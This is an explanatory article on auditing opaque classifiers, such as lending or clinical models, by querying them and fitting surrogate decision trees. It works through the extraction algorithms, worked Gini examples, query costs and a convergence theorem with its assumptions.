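# Auditing black-box classifiers by extracting surrogate decision trees

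## What is a surrogate audit, and why use a decision tree?

A surrogate audit examines a classifier whose inner workings the auditor cannot see. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels, such as "approve" and "refuse" for a loan application. Many classifiers in medicine, lending and criminal justice are built by machine learning, so no person wrote down the rule they follow. The auditor, who may be a regulator or an outside researcher, sends the classifier many cases, collects its answers, and trains a much simpler model to give the same answers. The auditor then reads the simpler model, hoping to find the original's faults in it.

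Suppose a lender uses a classifier to approve or refuse loans based on each applicant's income and age, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The lender is the classifier's owner. The classifier is a black box to the auditor because she can choose an input and read the output, but can't see the code, weights or training data. A query is one input together with the classifier's answer. The auditor trains a simple model, called a surrogate, on the answers. Building the surrogate is called model extraction.

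She also has to decide which inputs to send. She draws them from a probability distribution called the query distribution, written P. In the lender's case, the easiest choice is to make every combination of income and age equally likely, though real applicants will not be distributed that way. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead fitted P to a set of example records so that their artificial inputs would resemble the real ones.

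Fidelity measures how well the surrogate matches the black box. For class labels, it is the share of inputs on which the two agree, counted only on inputs not used to build the surrogate. If they agree on 940 of 1,000 such inputs, fidelity is 94%. When a model returns a score instead of a label, auditors compare the two scores. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), for example, the log-odds (a rescaled probability) from surrogates of 32 clinical models differed from the originals' by 0.126 on average when a language model built the surrogates and by 0.186 when a human analyst did.

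Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy. A surrogate with perfect fidelity to a bad classifier makes the same mistakes as the classifier, which is what an audit needs. The confusion is harmful when someone reads the surrogate as a description of the world. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Several had high fidelity but predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

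### How a tree decides, and how CART grows one

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests in a fixed order. An input starts at the top (the root), and the result of each test determines which branch it follows, until it arrives at a leaf, which carries a label. Suppose for now that the lender's classifier happens to follow this small tree exactly:

- income above 0.6: approve
- income 0.6 or below:
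  - age 0.5 or below: refuse
  - age above 0.5:
    - income above 0.2: approve
    - income 0.2 or below: refuse

An applicant with income 0.4 and age 0.7 fails the first test, passes the second and third, and gets the loan. The same applicant would not get the loan if their age were 0.3.

The auditor doesn't know this tree and has to grow one from the classifier's answers. The standard method is CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. CART starts with all the labelled inputs in one group and looks for the cut, on one feature at one threshold, that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. A group is least mixed when it contains only one label and most mixed when it is half approvals and half refusals. The Gini gain of a cut is the drop in mixture, with each group weighted by its size. CART makes the cut with the largest gain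 and repeats the search inside each new group.

With uniform queries, the lender approves 60% of inputs. A cut on age at 0.5 would leave one group with 80% approvals and another with 40%, both still well mixed. A cut on income at 0.6 separates approvals from refusals better, because the lender approves everyone above it and one in three below it. CART therefore cuts on income first. Among the lower incomes, the best cut is now on age, because the lender refuses everyone at 0.5 or below. One more cut on income separates the remaining approvals from the refusals.

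The procedure is greedy, meaning it picks the best cut available at each step and never checks whether a worse first cut would have allowed a better tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reviews methods that search for the best tree as a whole, and several of the studies it cites report that these trees are a few percentage points more accurate than greedy ones. Greedy splitting remains common because it is fast.

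The only change needed to turn CART into a surrogate method is to train the tree on the black box's predicted labels instead of the true ones, as a code example in *ReasonX* (2026) shows.

### What an auditor wants to find out

The simplest question to ask in an audit is which inputs matter, and the answer sometimes reveals a mistake. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) trained a random forest (many decision trees that vote) to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, but wrongly left in a feature that records how long the cancer took to return. They then extracted a seven-node tree for each of ten random splits of the data. The invalid feature appeared in all ten trees and was the first test in six of them.

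An auditor will also want to know whether the classifier treats groups differently. One common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Under uniform queries, the lender approves 80% of applicants above age 0.5 and 40% of the rest, so the gap is 40 percentage points. The gap depends on P, and would be zero if every applicant had an income above 0.6. A gap also does not show whether the lender is acting unfairly, because fairness has several statistical definitions and, as Vidal and Ferry note, some of them cannot be satisfied at the same time when the groups' underlying rates differ.

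The auditor can measure the gap by counting answers, but the tree also shows where the gap arises. For the lender, it arises entirely among incomes between 0.2 and 0.6. In their workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from random forests that predict students' grades on a 20-point scale. Gender appeared in seven of the trees, always below past grades and past failures, and in five of those seven the affected students were the ones with low grades in another class. The forests behind the other three trees still gave male and female students average predictions that differed by 0.11 to 0.32 points, so a feature's absence from a small tree is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

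Finding out where the model is wrong is harder, because querying it returns only its predictions. To judge them, the auditor needs true outcomes or knowledge of the subject. When Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a forest that predicts diabetes risk, they noticed that one branch labeled patients over 50 with high cholesterol "low risk" if they had also been diagnosed with nail fungus or one of several other complaints. A physician told them that these complaints have no known connection with diabetes, and guessed that such patients had at least seen a doctor in the past year, who may have urged them to take preventive measures. A hospital that followed the classifier would withdraw help from people who needed it. The tree revealed this problem even though none of the features in the branch was among the forest's top 40 by a standard importance score, since the effect exists only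 in that subgroup.

### Other ways to look at a model

An explanation can also be local, covering one decision at a time. For example, the lender might tell a refused applicant that a higher income would have changed the result. One way to produce such explanations is to fit a surrogate only to inputs close to the applicant's case. *ReasonX* includes this option but warns that the result holds for that case alone. Local explanations are useful to the applicant but much less useful to an auditor, who would have to check them one by one and might still miss a pattern across them. A global surrogate covers the whole range of inputs at once, but *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) points out that it may smooth over regions where the model behaves differently, so some auditors will want local checks as well.

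A more radical alternative is for the lender to deploy a small tree in the first place, so that there is nothing to extract. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for this in high-stakes settings, and Vidal and Ferry relate her further objection that an approximate surrogate adds opacity and possible error of its own. The objection seems right, but the usual reply is that readable models can be less accurate. How much less depends on the task. For many tasks, several quite different models predict almost equally well, and one of them may be simple, but single trees are rarely competitive on complex tasks. In any case, the lender chooses the model, and an outside auditor has to work with that choice.

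### TREPAN and born-again trees

Extraction of this kind began in the mid-1990s because neural networks often predicted better than decision trees, but nobody could read them. Earlier methods for getting rules out of a network mostly depended on a particular architecture or training procedure. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin removed that requirement with TREPAN, an algorithm they introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN uses the network only to answer queries, and Craven and Shavlik pointed out that any other opaque model could take the network's place.

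In ordinary tree learning, each cut divides the training data, so the tests near the bottom of a tree are based on very few examples. TREPAN can add examples by generating new inputs that satisfy all the tests above a given point and having the network label them. Craven and Shavlik had it consider at least 1,000 instances before every cut. Because the number of nodes is limited, TREPAN also chooses to expand the leaf where this should help most, based on how many inputs reach the leaf and how often the tree disagrees with the network there.

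TREPAN was tested on four problems: heart disease, voting in the US Congress, and two DNA-reading tasks. Fidelity on held-out data ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. On all four problems, the extracted trees predicted the true labels more accurately than trees that C4.5, a leading tree learner of the time, learned directly from the data, though the difference was not statistically significant on one of the DNA tasks. The networks were more accurate still. On heart disease, the network was right 84.5% of the time, the TREPAN tree 81.8% and the C4.5 tree 71.0%.

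In 1996, Leo Breiman and Nong Shang described born-again trees, which also learn from a more complex model's answers. Two decades later, Bastani and colleagues used this method as a baseline for their own extraction algorithm. The name has since taken on a stricter meaning. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), it refers to the smallest single tree that exactly reproduces a collection of trees, and finding that tree requires access to the collection. Customers of a commercial prediction service can also misuse model extraction by training a copy on its answers and then no longer paying for the service.

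### Why trees, and how large

A surrogate has to be flexible enough to imitate the black box and simple enough to read, and trees meet both requirements reasonably well. With enough cuts, a tree can approximate almost any pattern of approvals and refusals. Each test uses a feature the reader already understands, such as income, whereas the internal units of a neural network seldom correspond to anything we have a name for. Craven (1996) makes a similar point about networks in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, and adds that a reader can easily see which features a tree uses and how they relate to each other.

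Bastani and colleagues found some experimental support for this. They gave 46 graduate students questions about the diabetes model to answer from a 31-node tree or from a rule list (a chain of "if, else if" statements). The students did better with the tree, although it was much larger. When asked which parts of the model applied to patients taking arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly from the tree and 65% from the list. But all 46 had a background in machine learning. A judge or a loan officer might find a 31-node tree much harder to understand, and the study did not test people without that background.

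A binary tree with 31 nodes has 15 tests and 16 leaves, enough for a full tree four tests deep. Craven and Shavlik also set their limit at 15 tests. A reader can check 16 leaves in an afternoon, but each further level can double the number, so a tree ten tests deep may have 1,024 leaves, which makes the surrogate unreadable too. Node counts can also understate a tree's complexity, because one test may combine several conditions. On one of the DNA tasks, TREPAN needed 10 tests on average and C4.5 needed 155, but TREPAN allows tests of the form "at least two of these three conditions hold". Counted by individual conditions, the figures were 36 and 155.

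Craven and Shavlik acknowledged that in some domains only a very large tree will describe a network faithfully. The auditor must then either keep the tree small and accept that it will be wrong about the network's decisions for some applicants, or let it grow too large to read.

### From the auditor's tree to the applicant's loan

Suppose the auditor now has a tree of readable size. Several things can separate it from the decisions that applicants actually receive.

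One source of error is the finite number of queries. The exact greedy tree, written T*, is the tree that greedy splitting would build if the auditor knew every probability under P exactly. The auditor's extracted tree is built from a sample instead, so it may split income at 0.58 instead of 0.6, or put the wrong feature, such as age, at the root. More queries should reduce these errors.

More queries will not help if T* itself is a poor copy of the classifier. The lender above was an easy case because its rule was already a small tree. If a lender instead approves whenever income and age add up to more than 1, the boundary between approvals and refusals is a slanted line, and a tree that tests one feature at a time can only follow it in steps. If the tree's size is limited, some error remains however many queries the auditor sends.

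The classifier that answered the auditor's queries may not be the one in use. The lender might retrain it the following month, or recognise the auditor's traffic and send it to a better-behaved model. The real decision might also depend on something the auditor neither sets nor sees, such as the branch that took the application. Fidelity on fresh queries measures how closely the auditor's tree matches the model that answered her, and any mismatch combines sampling error with the limits of small trees. It does not show whether applicants face the same model.

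## How is a tree extracted from a classifier that can only be queried?

An auditor who sets out to extract a tree typically has some example records and permission to query the classifier. Bastani and colleagues use the records only to build the query distribution P, and they take every label from new queries. Their algorithm grows the tree one split at a time:

1. Fit P to the records.
2. Start with a single leaf, which carries the classifier's most common answer under P.
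3. For each leaf, draw n new inputs from P that satisfy all the conditions on the path from the root, and query the classifier for their labels.
4. Find the feature and threshold with the largest Gini gain on those n inputs.
5. Split the leaf whose best gain is highest, and give each of the two new leaves the majority label of its inputs.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the tree reaches a chosen size k or no split has any gain.

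The gain in step 4 depends on how mixed the labels are. Take the group of inputs that satisfy some condition C, such as "income above 0.6". Its weighted Gini impurity is

$$H(f,C)=\Big(1-\sum_{y}\Pr_{x\sim P}[f(x)=y\mid C]^2\Big)\cdot\Pr_{x\sim P}[C]$$

where f(x) is the classifier's answer on input x and the sum runs over the possible labels y. The part in large brackets is the chance that two inputs drawn at random from the group have different labels. It is 0 for a group with one label and 0.5 for an even mix of two. The last factor is the group's share of all inputs, so a badly mixed group counts for little if few inputs reach it. (In their workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues printed the formula without the square, which would make every impurity zero.)

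If C_N stands for all the conditions on the path to leaf N, the gain from splitting that leaf on feature i at threshold t is the impurity that the split removes:

$$G(i,t)=H(f,C_N)-\big[H(f,C_{\text{low}})+H(f,C_{\text{high}})\big]$$

C_low adds the condition x_i ≤ t to C_N, and C_high adds x_i > t. The auditor estimates the label probabilities from n answers per leaf. Under mild conditions, her tree approaches the exact greedy tree T* as n grows.

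### One split by hand

Suppose a lender approves an application only if income exceeds 0.6 and age exceeds 0.5, and the auditor draws both features uniformly between 0 and 1. The lender approves 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of inputs. The impurity at the root is 1 − 0.2² − 0.8² = 0.32.

For example, a tree could cut on income at 0.6. The lender refuses everyone below the cut, so the impurity there is 0. 40% of the inputs are above the cut, and the lender approves half of them, so their weighted impurity is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The impurity before the cut is 0.32, so the gain is 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12.

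A cut on age at 0.5 also leaves one pure group of refusals. The other group holds half the inputs, and the lender approves 40% of them, so its weighted impurity is (1 − 0.4² − 0.6²) × 0.5 = 0.24. The gain is only 0.08, so the tree splits on income first. The threshold matters too, since cutting income at 0.5 would gain 0.08, and at 0.7 slightly less.

The low-income leaf is already pure and has nothing to gain. In the high-income leaf, a cut on age at 0.5 separates approvals from refusals completely and gains the remaining 0.20. The finished tree has two splits and five nodes:

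- income 0.6 or below: refuse
- income above 0.6:
  - age 0.5 or below: refuse
  - age above 0.5: approve

With 1,000 real queries at the root, the auditor would see about 200 approvals, and the lowest income among them would typically be about 0.602. Her first cut would fall just below that value, within a few thousandths of 0.6.

Every leaf in this tree is pure, so no further split has any gain. The algorithm also stops at a leaf with mixed labels if no single cut helps to separate them.

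### Drawing inputs that reach a given leaf

Step 3 requires inputs that satisfy a whole list of conditions, and Bastani and colleagues chose the form of P to make this easy. P is a mixture of K Gaussians, which one can picture as K bell-shaped clouds of points, each with its own centre. The clouds are axis-aligned, which means that within one cloud the features vary independently of each other. A standard iterative method, expectation maximisation, fits the clouds to the records. The density of P at an input x with d features is

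$$p(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\phi_j\prod_{i=1}^{d}\mathcal N(x_i;\mu_{ji},\sigma_{ji})$$

where φ_j is the share of inputs that come from cloud j, and μ_ji and σ_ji are the mean and standard deviation of feature i within it.

However long the path to a leaf, its conditions boil down to at most one lower limit s_i and one upper limit t_i for each feature, because "income above 0.6" makes "income above 0.2" redundant. The leaf is therefore a box. Some clouds lie mostly inside the box and others mostly outside, so their shares need adjusting:

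$$\tilde\phi_j=\frac{\phi_j\,q_{j1}\,q_{j2}\cdots q_{jd}}{Z},\qquad q_{ji}=\Phi(b_{ji})-\Phi(a_{ji})$$

Here a_ji = (s_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji and b_ji = (t_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji are the lower and upper limits, measured in standard deviations from the cloud's centre. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so q_ji is the probability that feature i of an input drawn from cloud j falls within its limits. Z makes the new shares add up to 1. To draw one input, the auditor picks a cloud at random according to the new shares and then draws each feature from that cloud's bell curve, cut off at the limits so that every draw lands in the box.

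Suppose 70% of inputs come from a cloud with mean income 0.3 and 30% from a cloud with mean income 0.8, both with standard deviation 0.1. On a path that requires income above 0.6, 0.1% of the first cloud's points and 98% of the second's qualify, so after the adjustment 99.7% of draws come from the second cloud. Z, the share of all inputs with income above 0.6, is about 0.294. This gives the auditor the factor Pr[C] in the impurity formula without querying the classifier. If the clouds were tilted, with income and age rising together, Z could not be computed from such a simple product.

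An alternative is rejection sampling, in which the auditor draws inputs from all of P and discards those that don't meet the conditions on the path to the node. If each split halves the inputs, a node five splits below the root receives 1 draw in 32, so collecting 1,000 points there takes about 32,000 draws. That is manageable, because the auditor can check the conditions before querying the classifier, and the discarded draws use computing time but no queries. But if each of the five conditions admits only one in ten of the inputs that reach it, collecting 1,000 points takes about 100 million draws.

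She could also label one large pool of inputs and pass it down the tree. For a perfectly balanced tree, this is no worse than sampling along each path, because a pool of 32,000 gives each of the 32 nodes at that depth about 1,000 points. It works less well when the tree splits on a rare feature. In the records behind the diabetes model, some diagnoses applied to only 1% or 2% of patients. If the root splits on such a diagnosis, only a few hundred of the 32,000 points reach the smaller side, and each further split divides those again.

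Bastani and colleagues measured the difference on that model by extracting ten trees with their path sampling method and ten with a born-again baseline, which used rejection sampling from the same mixture. They then counted how often two trees from the same method had the same feature and threshold at the same position. The share was 52% for path sampling and 22% for the baseline with n = 2,000, and 67% and 25% with n = 20,000. Path sampling made the trees far more repeatable, but even with the larger n, a third of the nodes still differed between runs.

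### Fixed sets, born-again trees and TREPAN

In the least demanding approach, the auditor has the classifier label only records she already holds, then runs CART on the labeled records, as in the *ReasonX* example. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) calls fitting a readable model to a forest's predictions "oracle coaching" and compares it with methods that select one representative tree from the forest itself. An auditor with only query access cannot use those methods.

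Each split divides the records further, so a fixed set soon leaves too few to choose splits reliably. Bastani and colleagues had 404 training records for the diabetes model, each with 384 features. In a balanced tree with 15 splits, the last eight would each be chosen using about 50 patients. With hundreds of features available, some feature will separate 50 patients well by chance.

Breiman and Shang's born-again trees are fitted to artificial records made from the real ones. Jiang (2022) describes the method in *A Comparison of Single Tree Models*. It picks a real record at random and, with probability one half, replaces one of its feature values with the value of that feature in another random record. The complex model then labels the result. Jiang repeated this until there were ten times as many artificial cases as real ones, and fitted a tree to them. On each of six datasets with numerical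 outcomes, born-again trees of depth 3 predicted the true outcomes better than CART trees of the same maximum depth, although they had more leaves on five. The artificial cases stay close to real ones, since at most one value changes. However, no new cases are generated as the tree grows, so the lower splits are still based on a shrinking share of the data.

TREPAN samples along the path, as Bastani and colleagues did two decades later. The two methods differ mainly in the distribution they sample from. Craven and Shavlik modelled each feature separately, with frequency counts for discrete features and a smoothed histogram for continuous ones, and drew the features independently. This loses every relationship between features. If age and years in work rise together in the records, TREPAN will still query the network about 20-year-olds with 30 years of experience. The Gaussian mixture used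 by Bastani and colleagues can avoid most such cases by fitting separate Gaussians to younger and older people.

TREPAN also builds its tests differently. It first finds the best ordinary split, judged by gain ratio (a relative of Gini gain based on entropy), and then tries to extend it into an "at least m of these n conditions" test. Each step adds one condition and either keeps m the same or raises it by one. TREPAN's stopping rule is also more careful, as it finishes a leaf only after making enough queries to establish with high confidence that nearly all inputs there have the same label. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, this meant 95% confidence that at most 5% of the inputs were exceptions.

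TREPAN also expands leaves in a different order from the method of Bastani and colleagues. It starts with the leaf where the tree disagrees most with the network, while their method starts with the leaf whose best split gives the largest gain. If a leaf had many errors that no single split could reduce, TREPAN would expand it first and their method would leave it until last.

### How many queries make a split repeatable?

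Two auditors who follow the same procedure on the same classifier will draw different inputs and may extract different trees. Zhou and Hooker (2016), in *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation*, worked out how many inputs each auditor must draw for both to probably choose the same split.

They compare two candidate splits on the same n queries. Write D for the amount by which the first split's estimated gain exceeds the second's. Each gain is built from averages over the queries, so when n is large D follows roughly a normal distribution around the true difference, with a variance of σ²/n that the auditor can estimate from the same answers. A second auditor's D would differ from hers with variance 2σ²/n, because both samples are random. The first split should therefore win again with probability of at least about 1 − α if

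$$D>z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

where z_α is about 1.28 for α = 0.1, the level that Zhou and Hooker used.

For the lender above, the income split's gain is 0.04 higher than the age split's, and σ² is about 0.089, so about 180 queries are enough to determine which gain is larger. If the gains differed by 0.004 and σ² stayed the same, it would take about 18,000 queries, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

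The auditor doesn't know the true difference in advance, so Zhou and Hooker increase n in stages. If the estimated chance of a reversal is 30% after 1,000 queries, for example, the formula gives about 6,000 queries to reduce it to 10%. With many candidate splits, they add up the chances that each one overtakes the leader, which gives a conservative estimate. To limit the number of candidates, they allow only thresholds halfway between neighbouring values in the original records that reach the node. If two splits had exactly equal gains, the procedure would never stop, so they cap n and take the current leader when they reach the cap.

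A test of this method used a random forest trained on 836 patients to detect severe depression from 88 survey questions. With a cap of 1,000,000 queries per split, 92 of 100 trees extracted from the forest had identical splits in the top four layers. Some splits still hit the cap, probably because so many questions and answers offered nearly equal gains. Raising the cap from 100,000 to 1,000,000 made the extracted trees more consistent with each other but did not improve their agreement with the forest, which was about 90%.

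This should worry auditors, most of whom use far fewer queries. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, warned that many published trees may reflect the particular sample more than the model behind them. They applied their method to a forest trained on the COMPAS data (criminal records and risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida) to produce a tree that others could examine for racial bias. A split on race would be poor evidence if it disappeared when the tree was rebuilt from another sample. They also devised a test of whether the differences inside a leaf are real or just noise in the forest's training, but it requires access to the forest's individual trees, so an auditor who can only send queries cannot use it.

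In *Distillation Decision Tree*, Lu and Lee (2022) criticized the earlier work on stability for covering only one splitting criterion and giving no conclusive conditions for when splits converge. Their theorems cover Gini, entropy and squared error, but assume that one split is uniquely best. When two features are near copies, such as monthly and annual income, no realistic number of queries will settle which to split on first, so it is probably sensible to report both.

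### Choices that change the tree

The choice of P can matter as much as the classifier. The lender in the earlier example requires income above 0.6 and age above 0.5. If 90% of the auditor's inputs now have incomes above 0.6, with age still uniform, the income split gains only 0.045 because it separates out so few refusals. The age split gains 0.405, so age moves to the root. The old and new trees both reproduce the lender's rule exactly, so an auditor who takes the root to be the feature this lender cares about most is partly seeing the effect of her own choice of inputs. To learn how the lender treats its applicants, she should fit P to applicants. Lu and Lee instead draw each feature at random across its whole range, which gives more weight to unusual cases.

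Any generator will produce some inputs that no applicant could have. The classifier learned nothing about such inputs in training, so its answers there may be arbitrary, and the tree can waste splits on them. Bastani and colleagues list richer input distributions among the tasks for future work. Zhou and Hooker stay closer to the data by adding random noise to real records that reach the node, but few records may reach a node deep in the tree. The noise must also be large enough to avoid near-duplicates of the same few people and small enough to avoid impossible applicants.

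Categorical features need separate treatment because the formulas above are for numerical features, though Bastani and colleagues say the method extends easily to categories. A Gaussian fitted to a yes-or-no feature coded as 0 and 1 would generate values such as 0.37, which a real classifier might reject or handle incorrectly. TREPAN avoids this by using frequency counts, and its tests on categories take the form "is the colour red?". Zhou and Hooker occasionally switch a record to a neighbouring category, which makes sense for survey answers on a scale but less sense for categories such as postcodes.

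If the classifier returns scores, the auditor can use them instead of labels. Zhou and Hooker label each input with the forest's predicted class probabilities and average these, where Bastani and colleagues would count labels. Scores carry more information because they distinguish an approval at 0.51 from one at 0.99. They can also lead the tree to keep splitting a group of applicants whom the lender approves in full, because the scores within the group vary. The extra splits help an auditor who wants to know who was nearly rejected, but are unnecessary if she only cares about decisions. Many owners return only the label, so the auditor has to use that.

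Bastani and colleagues used n = 1,000 for the diabetes model and n = 200 for a program with only four input features that balances a pole on a moving cart. They define k in two ways, so anyone comparing results should check which definition applies. In their description of the algorithm, a tree of size k has k − 1 splits, while in their experiments k is the total number of nodes. A 31-node tree has size 16 under the first definition and 31 under the second.

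### What a 31-node tree costs in queries

A 31-node tree has 15 splits, so with n = 1,000 the auditor needs at least 15,000 queries. The actual number is higher because she has to estimate the gain at a leaf before deciding whether to expand it, and Bastani and colleagues use additional samples for that choice. By the time she makes the fifteenth split, she has considered 29 nodes, which takes 29,000 queries at 1,000 per node.

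The table gives rough costs for a balanced tree of this size, starting from 404 records as in the diabetes study.

| Method | Inputs sent to the classifier | Queries for 15 splits |
|---|---|---|
| CART on a fixed set | the records themselves | 404 |
| Born-again, ten times the data | records with at most one value swapped | 4,040 |
| TREPAN, 1,000 instances per split | features drawn independently along each path | about 14,000, plus those for its stopping rule |
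| Gaussian mixture, n = 1,000 | draws from P along each path | 15,000 to 29,000 |
| Single-tree approximation, cap of 1,000,000 | real records plus noise along each path | up to 15 million |

A regulator with a copy of the model on her own computer could run any of these methods. At ten queries a second, the Gaussian mixture takes less than an hour and the last method up to 17 days. If the lender limits an outsider to 1,000 queries a day, the mixture would take two weeks to a month and the last method up to 41 years.

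## What does the convergence theorem guarantee?

An auditor who sends enough queries will almost certainly extract a tree that gives nearly the same answers as the exact greedy tree T*. Bastani and colleagues proved this as Theorem 3.4 of their main extraction paper. The theorem covers only the error from using a finite sample.

Write T̂ for the tree she extracts with n queries per node. For any ε > 0 and δ > 0, however small, there is an n such that

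$$\Pr\Big[\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[\hat T(x)=T^*(x)\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon\Big]\ge 1-\delta$$

The inner probability is over a new input drawn from P, and the outer one is over the auditor's random queries. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, for instance, for some n she has at least a 95% chance of extracting a tree that agrees with T* on at least 98% of inputs. The disagreements may all be in one group of inputs. If applicants over 70 make up 1.5% of P, her tree could differ from T* on every one of them and still meet the 98% standard.

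### The conditions

The first assumption is that P has a continuous, bounded density that is zero outside some bounded region. This rules out lumps of probability at a single value. If 10% of applicants had an income of exactly 0.6, a threshold of 0.5999 instead of 0.6 would send all of them down the wrong branch, and no finite sample could make the threshold exact. Gaussian densities never reach zero, so Bastani and colleagues suggest cutting off their far tails, which hardly affects either tree. The density of the uniform distribution in the lender example jumps at its edges, so it isn't strictly continuous. The proof still works because it uses continuity only to show that the gain changes smoothly with the threshold, which is true whenever P has no lumps. A yes-or-no feature has all its probability at two values, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover a model that relies on diagnoses,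 as the diabetes model does, unless the auditor treats each diagnosis as a continuous number.

The second assumption is that every node has one best split and every leaf has one most common label. Bastani and colleagues consider exact ties very unlikely in practice, and they are probably right for models trained on real data. But simple rules can produce ties. Suppose a lender approves applicants whenever income and age add up to more than 1, and the auditor extracts a tree with only one cut. Under uniform queries, cutting income at 0.5 and cutting age at 0.5 both gain exactly 0.125, so there is no single T* to converge to. Which tree she gets depends on chance, and the two possible trees assign opposite labels to half of all inputs.

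For simplicity, the proof also assumes that both trees are complete, with every branch continuing to the same depth D. Together with the uniqueness assumption, this excludes even the lender that requires income above 0.6 and age above 0.5. That lender refuses everyone with a low income, so all further cuts among low incomes tie with a gain of zero. The tie is harmless because any of these cuts produces two leaves labeled "refuse".

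The last condition, that the same input always gets the same answer, is implied only by the notation, which writes the classifier as a function f. It may not hold if the answer depends on hidden context.

### How the proof works

The proof works down from the root, pairing each node of T* with the node at the same position in the extracted tree. The routing error of a pair is the probability, under P, that an input reaches one of the two nodes but not the other. It is zero at the root, because every input starts there in both trees.

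Now suppose the routing error is small at some parent node. The argument for its children has three steps:

1. The auditor's estimated gain is close to the true gain at every threshold at once. Her estimate is off partly because she has a finite sample and partly because slightly different inputs reach her version of the node, and both errors shrink as n grows.
2. Her best threshold t is therefore close to the true best threshold t*. Since t* is the only maximum, the true gain outside any small window around t* is lower by at least some fixed amount. Once her estimated curve is within half that amount of the true curve everywhere, its peak must lie inside the window.
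3. The routing error at the child is at most the parent's routing error plus p_max · |t − t*|, where p_max is the highest value of the density. If both terms are small, so is the sum.

The root of the lender's tree shows how the second and third steps work together. Splitting on income at 0.6 gives a gain of 0.12, and moving the threshold by 0.05 in either direction lowers the gain by at least 0.022. So if the auditor's estimated gain is never off by more than 0.011, her income threshold is between 0.55 and 0.65. Under uniform queries the density of income is 1, so at most 5% of applicants take the wrong branch.

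An input gets the same answer from both trees if it reaches leaves at the same position and those leaves have the same label. The labels match once the auditor has enough queries to tell which label is most common at each leaf. The total disagreement is then at most the sum of the routing errors over all the leaves. The proof allows each leaf a routing error of up to ε/K, where K is the number of nodes. For a complete 31-node tree and ε = 5%, that is about 0.16% per leaf.

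The appendix gives this argument only for classifiers with a single feature, so as written it doesn't cover a lender that looks at both income and age. Bastani and colleagues describe the general case as a straightforward extension with more bookkeeping, which seems right. With several features, the auditor must also pick the correct one, but there are only finitely many, and the estimated gains converge for each. The third step then needs a limit on the density of each feature taken alone, which the bounded region supplies. In the proof that the gains converge, one line subtracts two fractions with different denominators as if the denominators were equal, but a corrected calculation still gives the bound that the proof needs.

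### An earlier theorem for discrete features

The closest earlier result comes from research on data streams, where a program must learn from records as they arrive and cannot store them all. In *Mining High-Speed Data Streams* (2000), Domingos and Hulten introduced the Hoeffding tree, in which each node is split only after enough records have arrived to choose the split with confidence. They compared it with the tree a learner would build from unlimited data, which plays the same role as T*.

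The theorem covers discrete features and a source of records that doesn't change over time. If each split is wrong with probability at most δ, a record that passes through l levels takes different paths in the two trees with probability at most δ · l. If a fraction p of the records that reach each level stop there, the average path has 1/p levels, so the expected disagreement is at most δ/p. For example, if p is 1/4 and δ is 0.1%, the expected disagreement is at most 0.4%.

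Domingos and Hulten's result is stronger than Theorem 3.4 in one respect, because it counts two trees as disagreeing on a record whenever the record takes different paths through them, even if both paths end in the same label. The path should matter to an auditor who plans to read the tree. But their result is for discrete features, which make the problem much easier. There are finitely many possible tests, so the learner can pick exactly the right one. A learned threshold on a continuous feature is always slightly off, so slightly different inputs reach the next node, where the learner has to choose again. The main achievement of Theorem 3.4 is to show that these errors stay under control as the tree grows.

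Domingos and Hulten also gave an explicit number of records, which Theorem 3.4 does not. They relied on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent measurements is likely to be from the true average. If the measurements span a range R, then with probability 1 − δ the true average is no more than ε below the observed one, where

$$\varepsilon=R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

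The learner splits when the best feature scores more than ε above the second best. For a gap of 10% of the range and δ = 0.1%, the formula requires about 345 records, though the paper gives 380.

The inequality doesn't apply to Gini gain. Rutkowski, Pietruczuk and colleagues pointed out in *Decision trees for mining data streams based on the McDiarmid's bound* that it is about sums of independent numbers, and a gain computed from squared label shares is not such a sum. They instead used McDiarmid's inequality, which works for any quantity that changes only a little when one record changes. For Gini gain, it gives a formula of the same form, but with 8 in place of R.

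De Rosa (2016), in *Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming (BIG) Data*, found two more problems. First, if each gain has its own margin of error ε, the leading split can be chosen safely only when it is ahead by 2ε, but the original Hoeffding tree required only ε. Second, McDiarmid's inequality limits how far an estimate can be from its own average, but the average of an estimated Gini impurity is slightly below the true impurity. De Rosa derived a margin that allows for both. These corrections greatly affect the number of queries, as the lender example below shows.

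### Why the theorem gives no sample size

Theorem 3.4 states that a sufficient n exists for each classifier, but it doesn't give a way to calculate n. This is because the second step of the proof uses a general fact about continuous functions, which shows only that the gain drops by some positive amount outside the window. To calculate that amount, the auditor would need the true gain curve, and she is sending queries because she doesn't have it.

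No single n works for every classifier. If the lender that adds income and age gives income very slightly more weight, income is the unique best first split, so the assumptions hold and T* with a single cut is well defined. But for any fixed n, if the difference in weight is small enough, the auditor can hardly tell this lender from the one that weighs both equally. She will then choose age almost half the time, and when she does, her tree will disagree with T* on about half of all inputs. More queries would solve the problem for this lender, but the larger n would be too small for another lender with an even smaller difference.

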